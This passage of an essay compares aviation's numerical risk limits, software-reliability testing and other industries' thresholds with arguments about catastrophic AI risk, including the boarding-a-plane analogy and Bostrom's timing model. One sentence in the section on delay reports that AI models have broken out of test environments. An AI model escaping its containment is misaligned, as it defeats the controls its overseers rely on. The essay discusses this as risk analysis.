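Each probability is an average over all the hours that aircraft of that type will ever fly. The FAA also defines the terms in words, by how often a condition should occur in the life of one aircraft or of all aircraft of the type. The last column below relates the words to the numbers, using an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 100,000 hours before retirement.

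| Term | Probability per flight hour | Meaning in words | Expected number in the imaginary fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 10^-5 to 10^-3 | Should happen at least once in the life of each aircraft | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Remote | 10^-7 to 10^-5 | Unlikely in the life of any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them | 10 to 1,000 |
| Extremely remote | 10^-9 to 10^-7 | Unlikely in the life of any one aircraft, but may happen a few times across all aircraft of the type | 0.1 to 10 |
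| Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less | Should never happen to any aircraft of the type | 0.1 or less |

"Probable" is therefore a technical term that covers events most people would call rare. A condition with a probability of 10^-5 per hour occurs on about one in 50,000 two-hour flights. Someone who took one two-hour flight every day would wait an average of 137 years to experience it. Engineers call it probable because it happens about once to an aircraft that flies 100,000 hours.

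The boundaries are approximate because data on how often parts fail are rarely precise, so a calculated figure of 3 × 10^-9 may still pass as extremely improbable.

The scale partly follows expected loss. In the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the current rules, a "small number" of deaths in a hazardous condition meant one. At the hazardous limit of 10^-7 per hour, the expected loss is therefore 10^-7 deaths per hour. At the catastrophic limit of 10^-9 per hour, a condition that would kill 300 people has a similar expected loss of 3 × 10^-7 deaths per hour. But the catastrophic limit is no stricter for 500 deaths than for two, and the scale has no grade for anything worse than losing an aircraft.

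### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit goes back to Britain's certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators reached it in three steps:

1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6.
2. Roughly 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. Concorde's systems together should therefore cause fewer than 10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 severe accidents per hour.
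3. An aircraft was assumed to have no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the total equally among them gives 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 for each.

In the third step, regulators gave each condition an equal share of the total. The Concorde standard had limited only the total, but analysing every hazard to check it proved too laborious. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and still uses it.

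These steps start from the accident rate of the day, and the FAA's aim in 1982 was to stop the growing number of critical systems from making accidents more common. The steps therefore don't establish that a one-in-a-billion chance is morally acceptable. Someone who thought the airliners of the 1960s were too dangerous would have no reason to accept the limit.

The assumption of 100 conditions matters because small risks add up, which is also why the dam inspector could not safely ignore 1,000 anchors one at a time. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic conditions, each at the limit, they would together cause 10^-6 accidents per hour, as many as all causes combined in the 1960s. Even with 100 conditions at the limit, the combined rate would be 10^-7 per hour, and the imaginary fleet would suffer 10 catastrophes on average over its 100 million hours, though no single condition was likely to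 occur. The FAA says that its figures are not targets for the accident rate. Keeping the number of catastrophes well below 10 would require most of the conditions to be much rarer than the limit allows.

### Why a single failure must not be catastrophic

Engineers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure that the failure would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer can't satisfy this rule by calculating that a vital part will fail only once in a trillion hours.

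Engineers usually make a catastrophic failure acceptably unlikely by adding a second part that can take over if the first fails. If each part fails once per 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10. Engineers can check by testing that a part fails only once per 100,000 hours, but they have no practical way to check that a single part fails only once in 10 billion hours.

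The second part also protects against mistakes in the analysis. Suppose a manufacturing fault makes one part certain to fail. The aircraft is still safe unless the other part fails too, which has a 10^-5 chance of happening in any hour. With only one part, the same fault would guarantee a catastrophe, however low the calculated chance of failure.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Two pumps that draw on the same contaminated fluid can fail together, and so can two computers that share a power supply. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. On the 737 MAX, one faulty sensor was enough to set off MCAS, and Boeing relied on pilots to keep the malfunction from becoming catastrophic. The FAA now says that putting a probability on crew errors is not feasible for certification,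 although its risk analysis after the first MAX crash depended on such a probability.

A backup is also useless if it has already failed and nobody has noticed. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with a contaminated control valve. A short circuit then caused a thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, to deploy in flight. The crash killed 223 people, and the FAA cited it as a reason to tighten the rules on hidden failures.

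In the two-part example, a hidden failure greatly increases the risk. If mechanics don't check one of the parts for 10,000 hours, there is about a 10% chance that it has already failed. The chance of losing both in the next hour is then about 0.1 × 10^-5, or one in a million, which is 10,000 times the figure for two working parts. The current rules require manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical. For any that remain, one accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below one in 1,000, so a part that fails once per 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

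The rule has exceptions. Engineers may disregard a single failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, and the FAA does not let them use probabilities to reach that conclusion. This standard is closer to Smith's test of abnormality than to a de minimis threshold. Separate rules cover bursting engine rotors and airframe strength, including resistance to the kind of metal fatigue that destroyed the Comets.

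### How little a test can prove

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does run for n hours without failing, engineers can reject with 95% confidence any failure rate that would have given it less than a 5% chance of doing so. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives an upper bound of λ ≈ 3/n.

Running for 3,000 hours without a failure therefore supports a rate below one failure per 1,000 hours. Supporting a rate below 10^-9 per hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. With 100 aircraft flying day and night, the test would still last about 3,400 years.

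In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A system that only just met it would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than 10.

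Butler and Finelli also asked whether programmers could do better by fixing bugs as they found them. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the program kept improving at that pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

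Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by working out how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, t hours without a failure give only even odds of another t hours without one. After a failure-free 1,000-hour test, the chance of a further million hours without failure is 1,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 0.1%. Anyone much more confident than that needs other reasons, such as a long record with similar designs.

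They also cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, or about 2 × 10^-8 errors per hour. If the error were catastrophic, the rate from this one fault would be more than 20 times aviation's limit, yet no practical test would be likely to find the fault.

Backups are less effective against software faults. Identical copies contain the same mistake. Even versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using several reduces the risk much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Aviation therefore doesn't apply the 10^-9 figure to software faults and relies on strict development procedures to prevent them.

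Littlewood and Strigini were not satisfied with this arrangement. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that good practice doesn't guarantee extreme reliability and that there was little hard evidence of how much it helps. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but confidence in the results depends on whether the simulation is accurate. They suggested that regulators could set a less demanding requirement for some new systems and decide openly whether the public should accept the risk. The disagreement would then at least be about premise 4, as it should be, rather than about a probability nobody can check.

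### Downer on how airliners became reliable

Airliners crash so rarely for technical reasons that their critical systems appear to go more than a billion hours between catastrophic failures. John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, tries to explain this in his book *Rational Accidents*. He argues that engineering tests and models alone should not be able to achieve such reliability.

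*The Aviation Paradox* (2017) starts from the fact that every test only imitates real use. Engineers have to judge whether they have imitated everything that matters, and no further test can settle that completely. For ordinary machines, the differences between tests and real use seldom matter. But an engineer who wants a system to fail less than once in 10,000 hours has to anticipate combinations of weather, wear and human behaviour that occur about that often. Each tenfold improvement requires anticipating conditions ten times rarer. When the target is less than one failure in a billion hours, the main danger could easily be something nobody thought to test.

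Downer attributes this to the industry's learning from experience. Manufacturers built large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, investigators studied crashes and near misses, and engineers corrected the weaknesses they found. Manufacturers also changed their designs slowly so that the lessons from one aircraft still applied to the next, even when this meant postponing or giving up new materials and technologies that promised commercial advantages. Littlewood and Strigini had also said that small, stepwise changes were a reason people trusted conventional engineering.

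Some crashes are therefore part of how aviation became safe. Downer calls an accident "rational" if it results from a belief that was reasonable but turned out to be false. His *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) examines Aloha Airlines flight 243, which lost a large section of its cabin roof in 1988. He contrasts such accidents with the 737 MAX door plug that blew out in January 2024, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. He writes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that ordinary checks should catch missing bolts.

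A loss caused by missing bolts is usually unreasonable because people could have known about the danger, but a rational accident may not be, since nobody could have foreseen that particular failure. Still, Downer thinks people should expect *some* rational accidents in any complex new technology. Someone who releases such a technology widely therefore cannot later claim that all its failures were unforeseeable.

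The FAA's position is closer to Downer's than its table of probabilities might suggest. The agency has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service. It also does not accept a calculated probability of 10^-9 as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

A fleet's service record can confirm only part of the analysis, however. If the imaginary fleet flew all its 100 million hours without a crash caused by its systems, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such crashes would be 3 ÷ 100 million = 3 × 10^-8 per hour. That is below the 10^-7 that the British regulators allowed for all systems together, but 30 times the limit for a single catastrophic condition. A good record can therefore show that the aircraft is safe enough overall without showing that any particular calculation was right. It also can't separate the effect of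 slow design change from the effects of backups and formal analysis, because airliners had all three.

Downer argues that nuclear reactors lack the same support because there are too few of them, and their designs vary too much, to build up a comparable record. Their regulators have to depend on the calculations that, in his view, never explained aviation's success. He gives Concorde, a radically new design that flew in very small numbers, as an example of an airliner with the same problem. The aircraft comparison is harder still to apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once, because such a record may be impossible to build.

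### Nuclear plants, buildings and rockets

Other industries also set numerical limits, but they count different things.

| Activity in the United States | Event | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an airliner | Any one catastrophic failure condition | 10^-9 per flight hour |
| Running a nuclear plant | Prompt death of an average person living nearby, from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 5 × 10^-7 per year |
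| Putting up an ordinary building | Sudden structural failure that spreads widely, earthquakes excluded | 7 × 10^-7 per year |
| Launching a commercial rocket | Death or serious injury of any one member of the public | 10^-6 per launch |

The aviation figure looks by far the strictest mainly because it covers a single hour and a single condition. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year with 100 possible catastrophic conditions, each at the limit, would have a 100 × 10^-9 × 3,000 = 3 × 10^-4 chance of catastrophe each year, more than 400 times the figure for the building. A passenger who spent 20 hours a year on such aircraft would face an annual risk of about 2 × 10^-6.

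The limits also reflect different moral grounds. The nuclear goal compares a plant with dangers that its neighbours already face, much as the Concorde limit started from existing accident rates. Regulators still use background figures from the 1980s to turn the goal into a number, so it has not become stricter as everyday life has become safer. The launch limit protects members of the public, who, unlike the crew, have not agreed to the risk. Another limit caps expected casualties across the whole public at one per 10,000 launches, because tiny individual risks can add up when a rocket flies over a city.

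The US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for its dams come closest to a pure expected-loss rule. They aim to keep the expected loss of life below about 0.001 deaths per dam per year. A failure that would kill 100 people should therefore have a chance below one in 100,000 a year, and one that would kill 1,000 people a chance below one in a million. The bureau also treats premise 3 as an engineering duty. It wants risks reduced further wherever this is reasonably practicable, so meeting the numerical limit does not excuse ignoring a cheap improvement.

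It is easier to set a strict limit on failures than to show that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini report that the computer-based protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for Sizewell B, an earlier British plant. They complained that requirements had become 100 times stricter without matching progress in showing that systems met them. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini asked what regulators should do when costly analyses so often turn out to be wrong in concluding that accidents are sufficiently improbable.

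### Thresholds for AI

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly set capability thresholds instead of risk limits. A capability threshold specifies something a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place if tests show the model can do it. A risk limit caps the probability of a given harm once the safeguards are working. An aviation rule that worked like a capability threshold would require a second engine on any aircraft able to cross an ocean, without limiting how often both engines could fail.

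The choice is practical because developers can test what a model can do but have no service record from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. However, it leaves premise 4 unstated. A company can meet all its thresholds without telling anyone whether it considers a one-in-100 chance of disaster acceptable, or only one in a million.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list choosing risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept among the stages that have unresolved problems. They warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. The established approach begins with safety goals, such as their example that no single failure shall cause loss of life.

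In April 2026, Levy and Perl called on public authorities in *Bounding the Black Box* to set acceptable failure rates for AI, as they do in aviation. They found that the European Union, China and the United States all classify AI systems by risk, but that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They propose that a public authority first choose the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions the system will operate in. Engineers would then test statistically whether the system stays below that figure. This separates a moral and political decision about premise 4 from a factual question about premise 1, and would prevent developers from choosing their own limits after seeing the results.

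Their aviation precedent is less reassuring than they suggest. They write that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. But that record excludes the 737 MAX crashes, because the plane's MCAS software did what its designers had specified.

The proposed tests also cover only some kinds of failure. Levy and Perl demonstrate them on an automatic braking system, by making small random changes to inputs and measuring how close the system comes to a wrong answer. The method does not cover deliberate attacks. To estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for one, it fits a bell curve to the measurements and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the point of failure. On small networks where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were within 1% of it. But Levy and Perl note that the curve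 does not always fit well, for example when language models read text with random typing errors. For a limit near 10^-9, the estimate would depend on the far end of the curve, where a test of practical length contains no observations.

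## Whether the comparison with boarding an aircraft holds

Aviation regulators express premise 4 of the small-chance argument as a table of limits. People who warn about AI more often ask whether you would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Nearly everyone says no, but that answer applies to AI only if the reasons for refusing to board also apply to AI.

### Why people refuse to board

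Four features of ordinary air travel make it easy to refuse a flight with a 10% risk. The passenger has little to gain, perhaps a holiday. She will be safe if she stays at home, and she can take another flight. The normal risk is also far lower. Even at the accident rate of the 1960s, a two-hour flight carried a risk of about two in a million, and 10% is 50,000 times as high.

If every aircraft crashed on one flight in ten, people would still refuse to fly to a beach, but they could no longer say that a safer aircraft was available. The normally low risk of flying therefore matters mainly as evidence for premise 3, that a safer course exists and its drawbacks are bearable.

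Boarding a dangerous aircraft can be the right choice if the passenger has enough to gain. Suppose a woman on a remote island is gravely ill and has a 60% chance of dying if she stays. Surgery on the mainland would cut that to 10%, but the only aircraft has a 10% chance of crashing. If she boards, her chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, compared with 40% if she stays. She should board, and few people would call the pilot reckless for taking her.

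The answer changes again if a sound aircraft can reach her in two hours and the delay raises her chance of dying from 10% to 16%. Waiting then gives her an 84% chance of survival, slightly better than boarding now. If the sound aircraft needs six hours and the delay raises her chance of dying to 28%, she should take the dangerous flight.

Staying behind can be dangerous for healthy people too. If an army is shelling the airport and will probably kill 30% of those who remain, the faulty aircraft is the safer place. AI companies that expect a rival to build superintelligence anyway say they are in a similar position. But the danger they want to escape comes from rivals that are building it for the same reason, so an agreement not to build it could remove that danger.

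Finally, suppose the airline carries 300 sleeping people aboard without asking them. "Would you board?" is a question about what a person would choose for herself, but these passengers had no choice. The question now is whether the airline may take off, and someone who would accept the risk for herself could still answer no.

| Situation | Chance of dying on the faulty aircraft | Chance of dying otherwise | Likely answer |
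|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday flight | 10% | Close to zero | Stay at home |
| Medical evacuation, no other aircraft | 19% | 60% | Board |
| Medical evacuation, sound aircraft in two hours | 19% | 16% | Wait |
| Medical evacuation, sound aircraft in six hours | 19% | 28% | Board |
| Airport under attack | 10% | 30% | Board |
| Sleeping passengers at a safe airport | 10% | Close to zero | The airline may not take off |

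### Harris and Raskin

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, made the aircraft question famous. They gave a talk about AI to heads of institutions and media organizations, which the center released as a podcast on 24 March 2023. The same day, in a New York Times essay titled *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine that half the engineers who built an aircraft gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They wrote that technology companies were racing "to put all of humanity on that plane." They took both figures, the half and the 10%, from a 2022 survey of AI researchers.

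The essay left out what the other half of the engineers thought. But even if they saw no danger, a passenger who trusted all the engineers equally would put the chance of a crash at 5%, and she would still not board.

Raskin also put the question to the NBC presenter Lester Holt. "Leave me at the gate!" Holt replied, according to a transcript in *Video Link*.

The question spread quickly. Stuff (2023) repeated it in South Africa in April, and Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) did so in the Philippines in May. Other writers have since used aircraft comparisons. In 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), a video presenter writes that he can't stop thinking about a plane analogy he heard from Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Axios published a version with Boeing's head of safety after Coxon's resignation.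 In late November, BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) asked newsletter readers the original question in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*

Harris and Raskin thought the flight had a purpose. The Times essay accepts that AI could help to defeat cancer and solve the climate crisis, but argues that the height of this "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) makes the same argument about utopia and dystopia. The benefits would be worthless after a collapse, but a 10% chance of collapse leaves a 90% chance of enjoying them. Ignoring that 90% repeats Schell's mistake of treating a possible extinction as a certain one, and would also rule out the sick woman's flight to the mainland.

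### Flights have a record

The day after the essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the comparison "wildly misleading". He argued that engineers base flight safety on data and well-understood physics, whereas nothing meaningful supports the estimates for AI. He added that airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is dangerous, but AI experts benefit when people believe their systems are immensely powerful.

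Like Gold, Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support Hubinger's figure, whereas the odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than a century of records. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining many experts' hunches only produces another hunch.

These are good reasons to distrust the number, but weaker reasons to board. Someone who thinks the engineers have exaggerated the risk tenfold would still put the chance of a crash at 1%, and she wouldn't board for a holiday at that risk. Passengers also don't usually find it reassuring that an aircraft has no track record. The manufacturer has to show that an airliner is safe before it carries passengers. The Center for Humane Technology wants to shift the burden of proof in the same way, from citizens to the makers of AI.

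That burden can't fall on every invention. Nobody asks toaster makers, for example, to prove that toasters won't cause a catastrophe. Critics are entitled to ask for some reason to take the danger seriously, such as the known mechanism that Shue requires. The aircraft question can't provide one, because anyone who asks it stipulates that the engineers are worried.

Waiting for a record like aviation's could also take too long. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) uses this figure to mean that several basic disputes about AI are still open, and he doesn't claim that it is precise. He doesn't expect anyone to settle these disputes until it is too late to change course. If he is right, people who insist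 on aviation's standard of evidence before acting won't be able to act in time.

### Nobody can stay at the gate

Another difference between AI and aircraft suggests that the standard for AI should be stricter than aviation's. People can refuse to fly, but they can't opt out of the risk when a company tests a superintelligence. Harris complained on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO that nobody had agreed to let six people decide for eight billion. The case of the sleeping passengers therefore fits AI better than the holiday flight does.

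Another difference is that aviation improved by learning from accidents, as Downer describes, which was possible only because investigators and other aircraft remained afterwards. According to Fortune (2023), Harari conceded that people had raised similar fears about steam engines and aeroplanes, and that "in the end it was okay". But he said it had taken a century or more of failed experiments to get industrial society right, and he doubted that humanity would survive such experiments with AI.

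The boarding question also leaves out why it matters that everyone is on the same aircraft. If all eight billion people flew at once, each in a separate aircraft with an independent 10% chance of crashing, about 800 million would die and 7.2 billion would land. If they all shared one aircraft with the same chance of crashing, the expected number of deaths would still be 800 million, but there would be a 10% chance that everyone died. Each passenger faces the same risk in both cases, so someone who considers only her own safety has no reason to prefer the separate aircraft, even though they make humanity's survival almost certain.

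The comparison also oversimplifies the timing. Airline passengers know when they have boarded and when the plane is due to leave, but AI companies may release more capable systems one after another, with no single moment comparable to take-off. People would have more chances to stop, but it would not be obvious which chance was the last.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Nick Bostrom denies that staying at home is safe. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, because a roulette player risks his life for nothing and can safely put down the gun. A patient with advanced heart disease has a small chance of dying each day, and it adds up. Surgery is much more dangerous on the day itself, but it may give her many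 more years.

Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in the patient's position. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He answers the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone will also die if nobody does. This is true of each person now alive, but not of humanity, which has outlived every earlier generation. The patient therefore represents an individual, whereas people who compare AI to a loaded gun or a doomed aircraft usually worry about the species.

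His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for the rest of their lives. That rate is about 0.07% a year, so they would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

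(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x has to be below about 97%.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which success raises the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60. Taking the risk x then increases expected remaining life if (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x must be below 33%. In general, if success gives people an average of L remaining years, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/L.

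| Average years left after success | Break-even chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| 44.4 | 10% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 400 | 90% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

By this measure, even the 10% risk in the aircraft question would be worth accepting if success added four and a half years to the average life.

Replying to readers, Bostrom has said that the simple model is meant to show only that, given its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. That is the right way to read the arithmetic, but he labels these figures "Acceptable AI-risk" in his table headings, and he concludes that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth taking.

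### What the 97% assumes

In the model, a launch either kills everyone or rejuvenates everyone. The break-even risk stays high even if rejuvenation is unlikely. Suppose survivors have only a 10% chance of getting 1,400 years and otherwise get their usual 40. Their average is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the break-even risk is still 77%. If the chance of rejuvenation is only 1%, the average is 53.6 years and the break-even risk is 25%. A reader who finds it absurd to accept a 25% chance of universal death for a 1% chance of rejuvenation is rejecting expected lifespan as a guide, much as someone might refuse to pay Pascal's mugger.

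Bostrom accepts that people may not value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He therefore tries a curve from health economics that makes the value of a lifespan of L years proportional to L^0.74. In the simple model, this lowers the break-even risk from 97% to only about 93%, and from 33% to 26% for the smaller benefit. But someone who valued life this way and had 40 years left would still accept a coin flip between dying now and living for another 103 years.

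The surgery comparison has the same weakness Shendruk finds in the aircraft question. Heart surgeons know roughly how many of their patients die and how long the others live. Nobody has performed Bostrom's operation, so there is no record of its danger or its benefits.

Bostrom also counts only people who already exist. He explicitly leaves future generations for later work and has defended this approach as a way to examine one part of a more complicated moral view. Leaving them out affects the result most when the benefit is small. Suppose an average person cares about humanity's survival as much as about her own remaining 40 years, and humanity will survive if nobody launches. For the smaller benefit, the condition becomes (1 − x) × (60 + 40) > 40 + 40, and the break-even risk drops from 33% to 20%. For the 1,400-year benefit, it drops only to 94%, so a critic who relies on future people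 alone has to give them far more weight than this example does.

According to a note in the paper, x can stand for the expected share of people who die. The model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find such a plan monstrous, even though it would leave 240 million survivors to rebuild. Bostrom has replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. This distinction is reasonable, but once he relies on it, life expectancy alone no longer determines what people may do.

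### Waiting for a better surgeon

Bostrom's patient, like the woman on the island, might do better to wait. The simple model has only two options, "now" and "never", so most of the paper examines delay.

In the first of these models, the risk of a launch falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Waiting lowers the risk, but some people die of ordinary causes before they can benefit. Let p be the risk of launching today, m₀ the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, let r = −ln(1 − g). The wait that gives the longest average life is

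t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. Some results are:

| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 years | 3.4% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

Waits are longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years.

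The first row of the table depends on Bostrom's questionable simplification that 2.5% of people die every year. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth in a year, it will then be 9%. With 2.5% of people dying during that year, an average person's chance of living to enjoy a successful launch falls from 90% to 0.975 × 0.91 = 88.7%. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. At that rate, the chance rises to 0.992 × 0.91 = 90.3%, and a year's wait is worthwhile. The model applies the same death rate every year, whereas most people with 40 years left will die decades from now. It therefore overstates how many people would die during a short wait, though it understates how many would die during a very long one, as today's population grows old.

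His later models separate the time before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system, sharply for weeks or months and then more gently for about a year, before slowing down. In these models, the best pause often lasts a few months to a few years and comes just before full deployment. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach the point where the system can be built quickly and then take time before fully deploying it.

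This assumes that a finished system is safe until it is launched. Bostrom allows that the world may grow more dangerous in the meantime, but he counts the catastrophe itself as a risk of launching. But AI models have already broken out of test environments, as Marks pointed out in September. If a superintelligence could do the same, the danger would begin before the launch, and hurrying to build one in order to study it would be much less attractive.

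Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model, and a system fails each test at a rate equal to its true risk. A system with a 10% risk therefore passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass is only weak evidence that a system is the safer of the two. It would be much stronger evidence if the risks were 1% and 99%, because the safer system would then be 99 times as likely to pass. Such tests can't certify that a system is good, although they can catch a terrible one. They still help in the model because the people in charge can launch early after repeated passes and delay after failures.

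He writes that none of this implies a particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, development might move to less scrupulous countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause until a rival catches up, but he thinks any current lead is a few months. A single company may therefore be unable to take even the pause that is best in his models. He considers many of these outcomes quite plausible but gives no probabilities for them, so his list can't show that a pause would be worse than no pause.

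### Who consents to the operation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions a surgeon's need for the patient's agreement. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström praises Bostrom's influence on his thinking about AI but calls the push for speed abhorrent. He describes Bostrom's decision to postpone considering future generations as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions, and he fears that policymakers will take those conclusions literally.

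He also thinks the model leaves out what people want. He expects that ordinary people would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, and some very sick people would surely disagree. But if he is right about most people, average length of life is a poor measure of what they have to gain.

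Bostrom recognizes that people's interests conflict. Suppose launching has a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 20 years to each person's life. Launching raises the life expectancy of a man with 5 years left to 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 years, but cuts that of a young woman with 60 years left to 0.5 × 80 = 40. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch. In ordinary medicine this conflict doesn't arise, because the man can have a risky operation without exposing the woman to the risk.

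Häggström asks for the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a complete ban. Majority consent would be far more than anyone has sought so far, but the minority who voted no would still face the risk, unlike people who decline to board an aircraft.

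## What counts as a failure and how probable it is

The aircraft question is easy to answer partly because it leaves little to interpret. Everyone knows what a crash is, the flight lasts a few hours, and whoever asks the question supplies the 10% chance. Real warnings are less clear, because people may disagree about which events count as failures, how much time or use a probability covers, and whether the number is a frequency or a credence. A sceptic can object that "probable failure" therefore has no single meaning, and that premise 1 of the small-chance argument, that the act carries a chance of catastrophe, is too vague to assess.

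### Hits, misses and a glancing blow

In Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a nuclear missile is heading for Chicago and the United States launches two interceptors, each carrying a device meant to destroy the warhead by colliding with it in space. *A House of Dynamite Explodes the Missile Defense Myth*, a review in The New Republic, describes how the Secretary of Defense reacts when he hears that the interceptors have a 61% chance of success. He calls this a coin toss and asks whether that is all $50 billion can buy. One device then fails to separate from its rocket, and the other misses.

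The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the real system, thought the film was wrong. The Japan Times reported that the agency wrote an internal memo on 16 October 2025 to prepare its leaders for questions about the plot. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2025) quotes the memo's claim that the interceptors have had a "100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade."

That record is small. In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, Laura Grego (2025), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts only three tests in the past decade. The agency has carried out 20 in about 25 years, and roughly half failed. A report she co-wrote for the American Physical Society counts 11 hits, or 55%.

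Even that count depends on how a hit is defined. In 2006 an interceptor struck its target a "glancing blow" without destroying it. The agency called this a hit, while the Pentagon's independent testing office scored it as no kill. If the 11 hits include this test, a stricter count gives 10 out of 20, or 50%. If they leave it out, a more generous count gives 12 out of 20, or 60%. An engineer checking whether the guidance works has some reason to call a glancing blow a success, but someone living in Chicago needs the warhead destroyed.

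Three hits in three tests are also compatible with very different levels of reliability.

| True chance of a hit | Chance of three hits in three tests |
|---|---|
| 37% | 5% |
| 55% | 17% |
| 61% | 23% |
| 90% | 73% |

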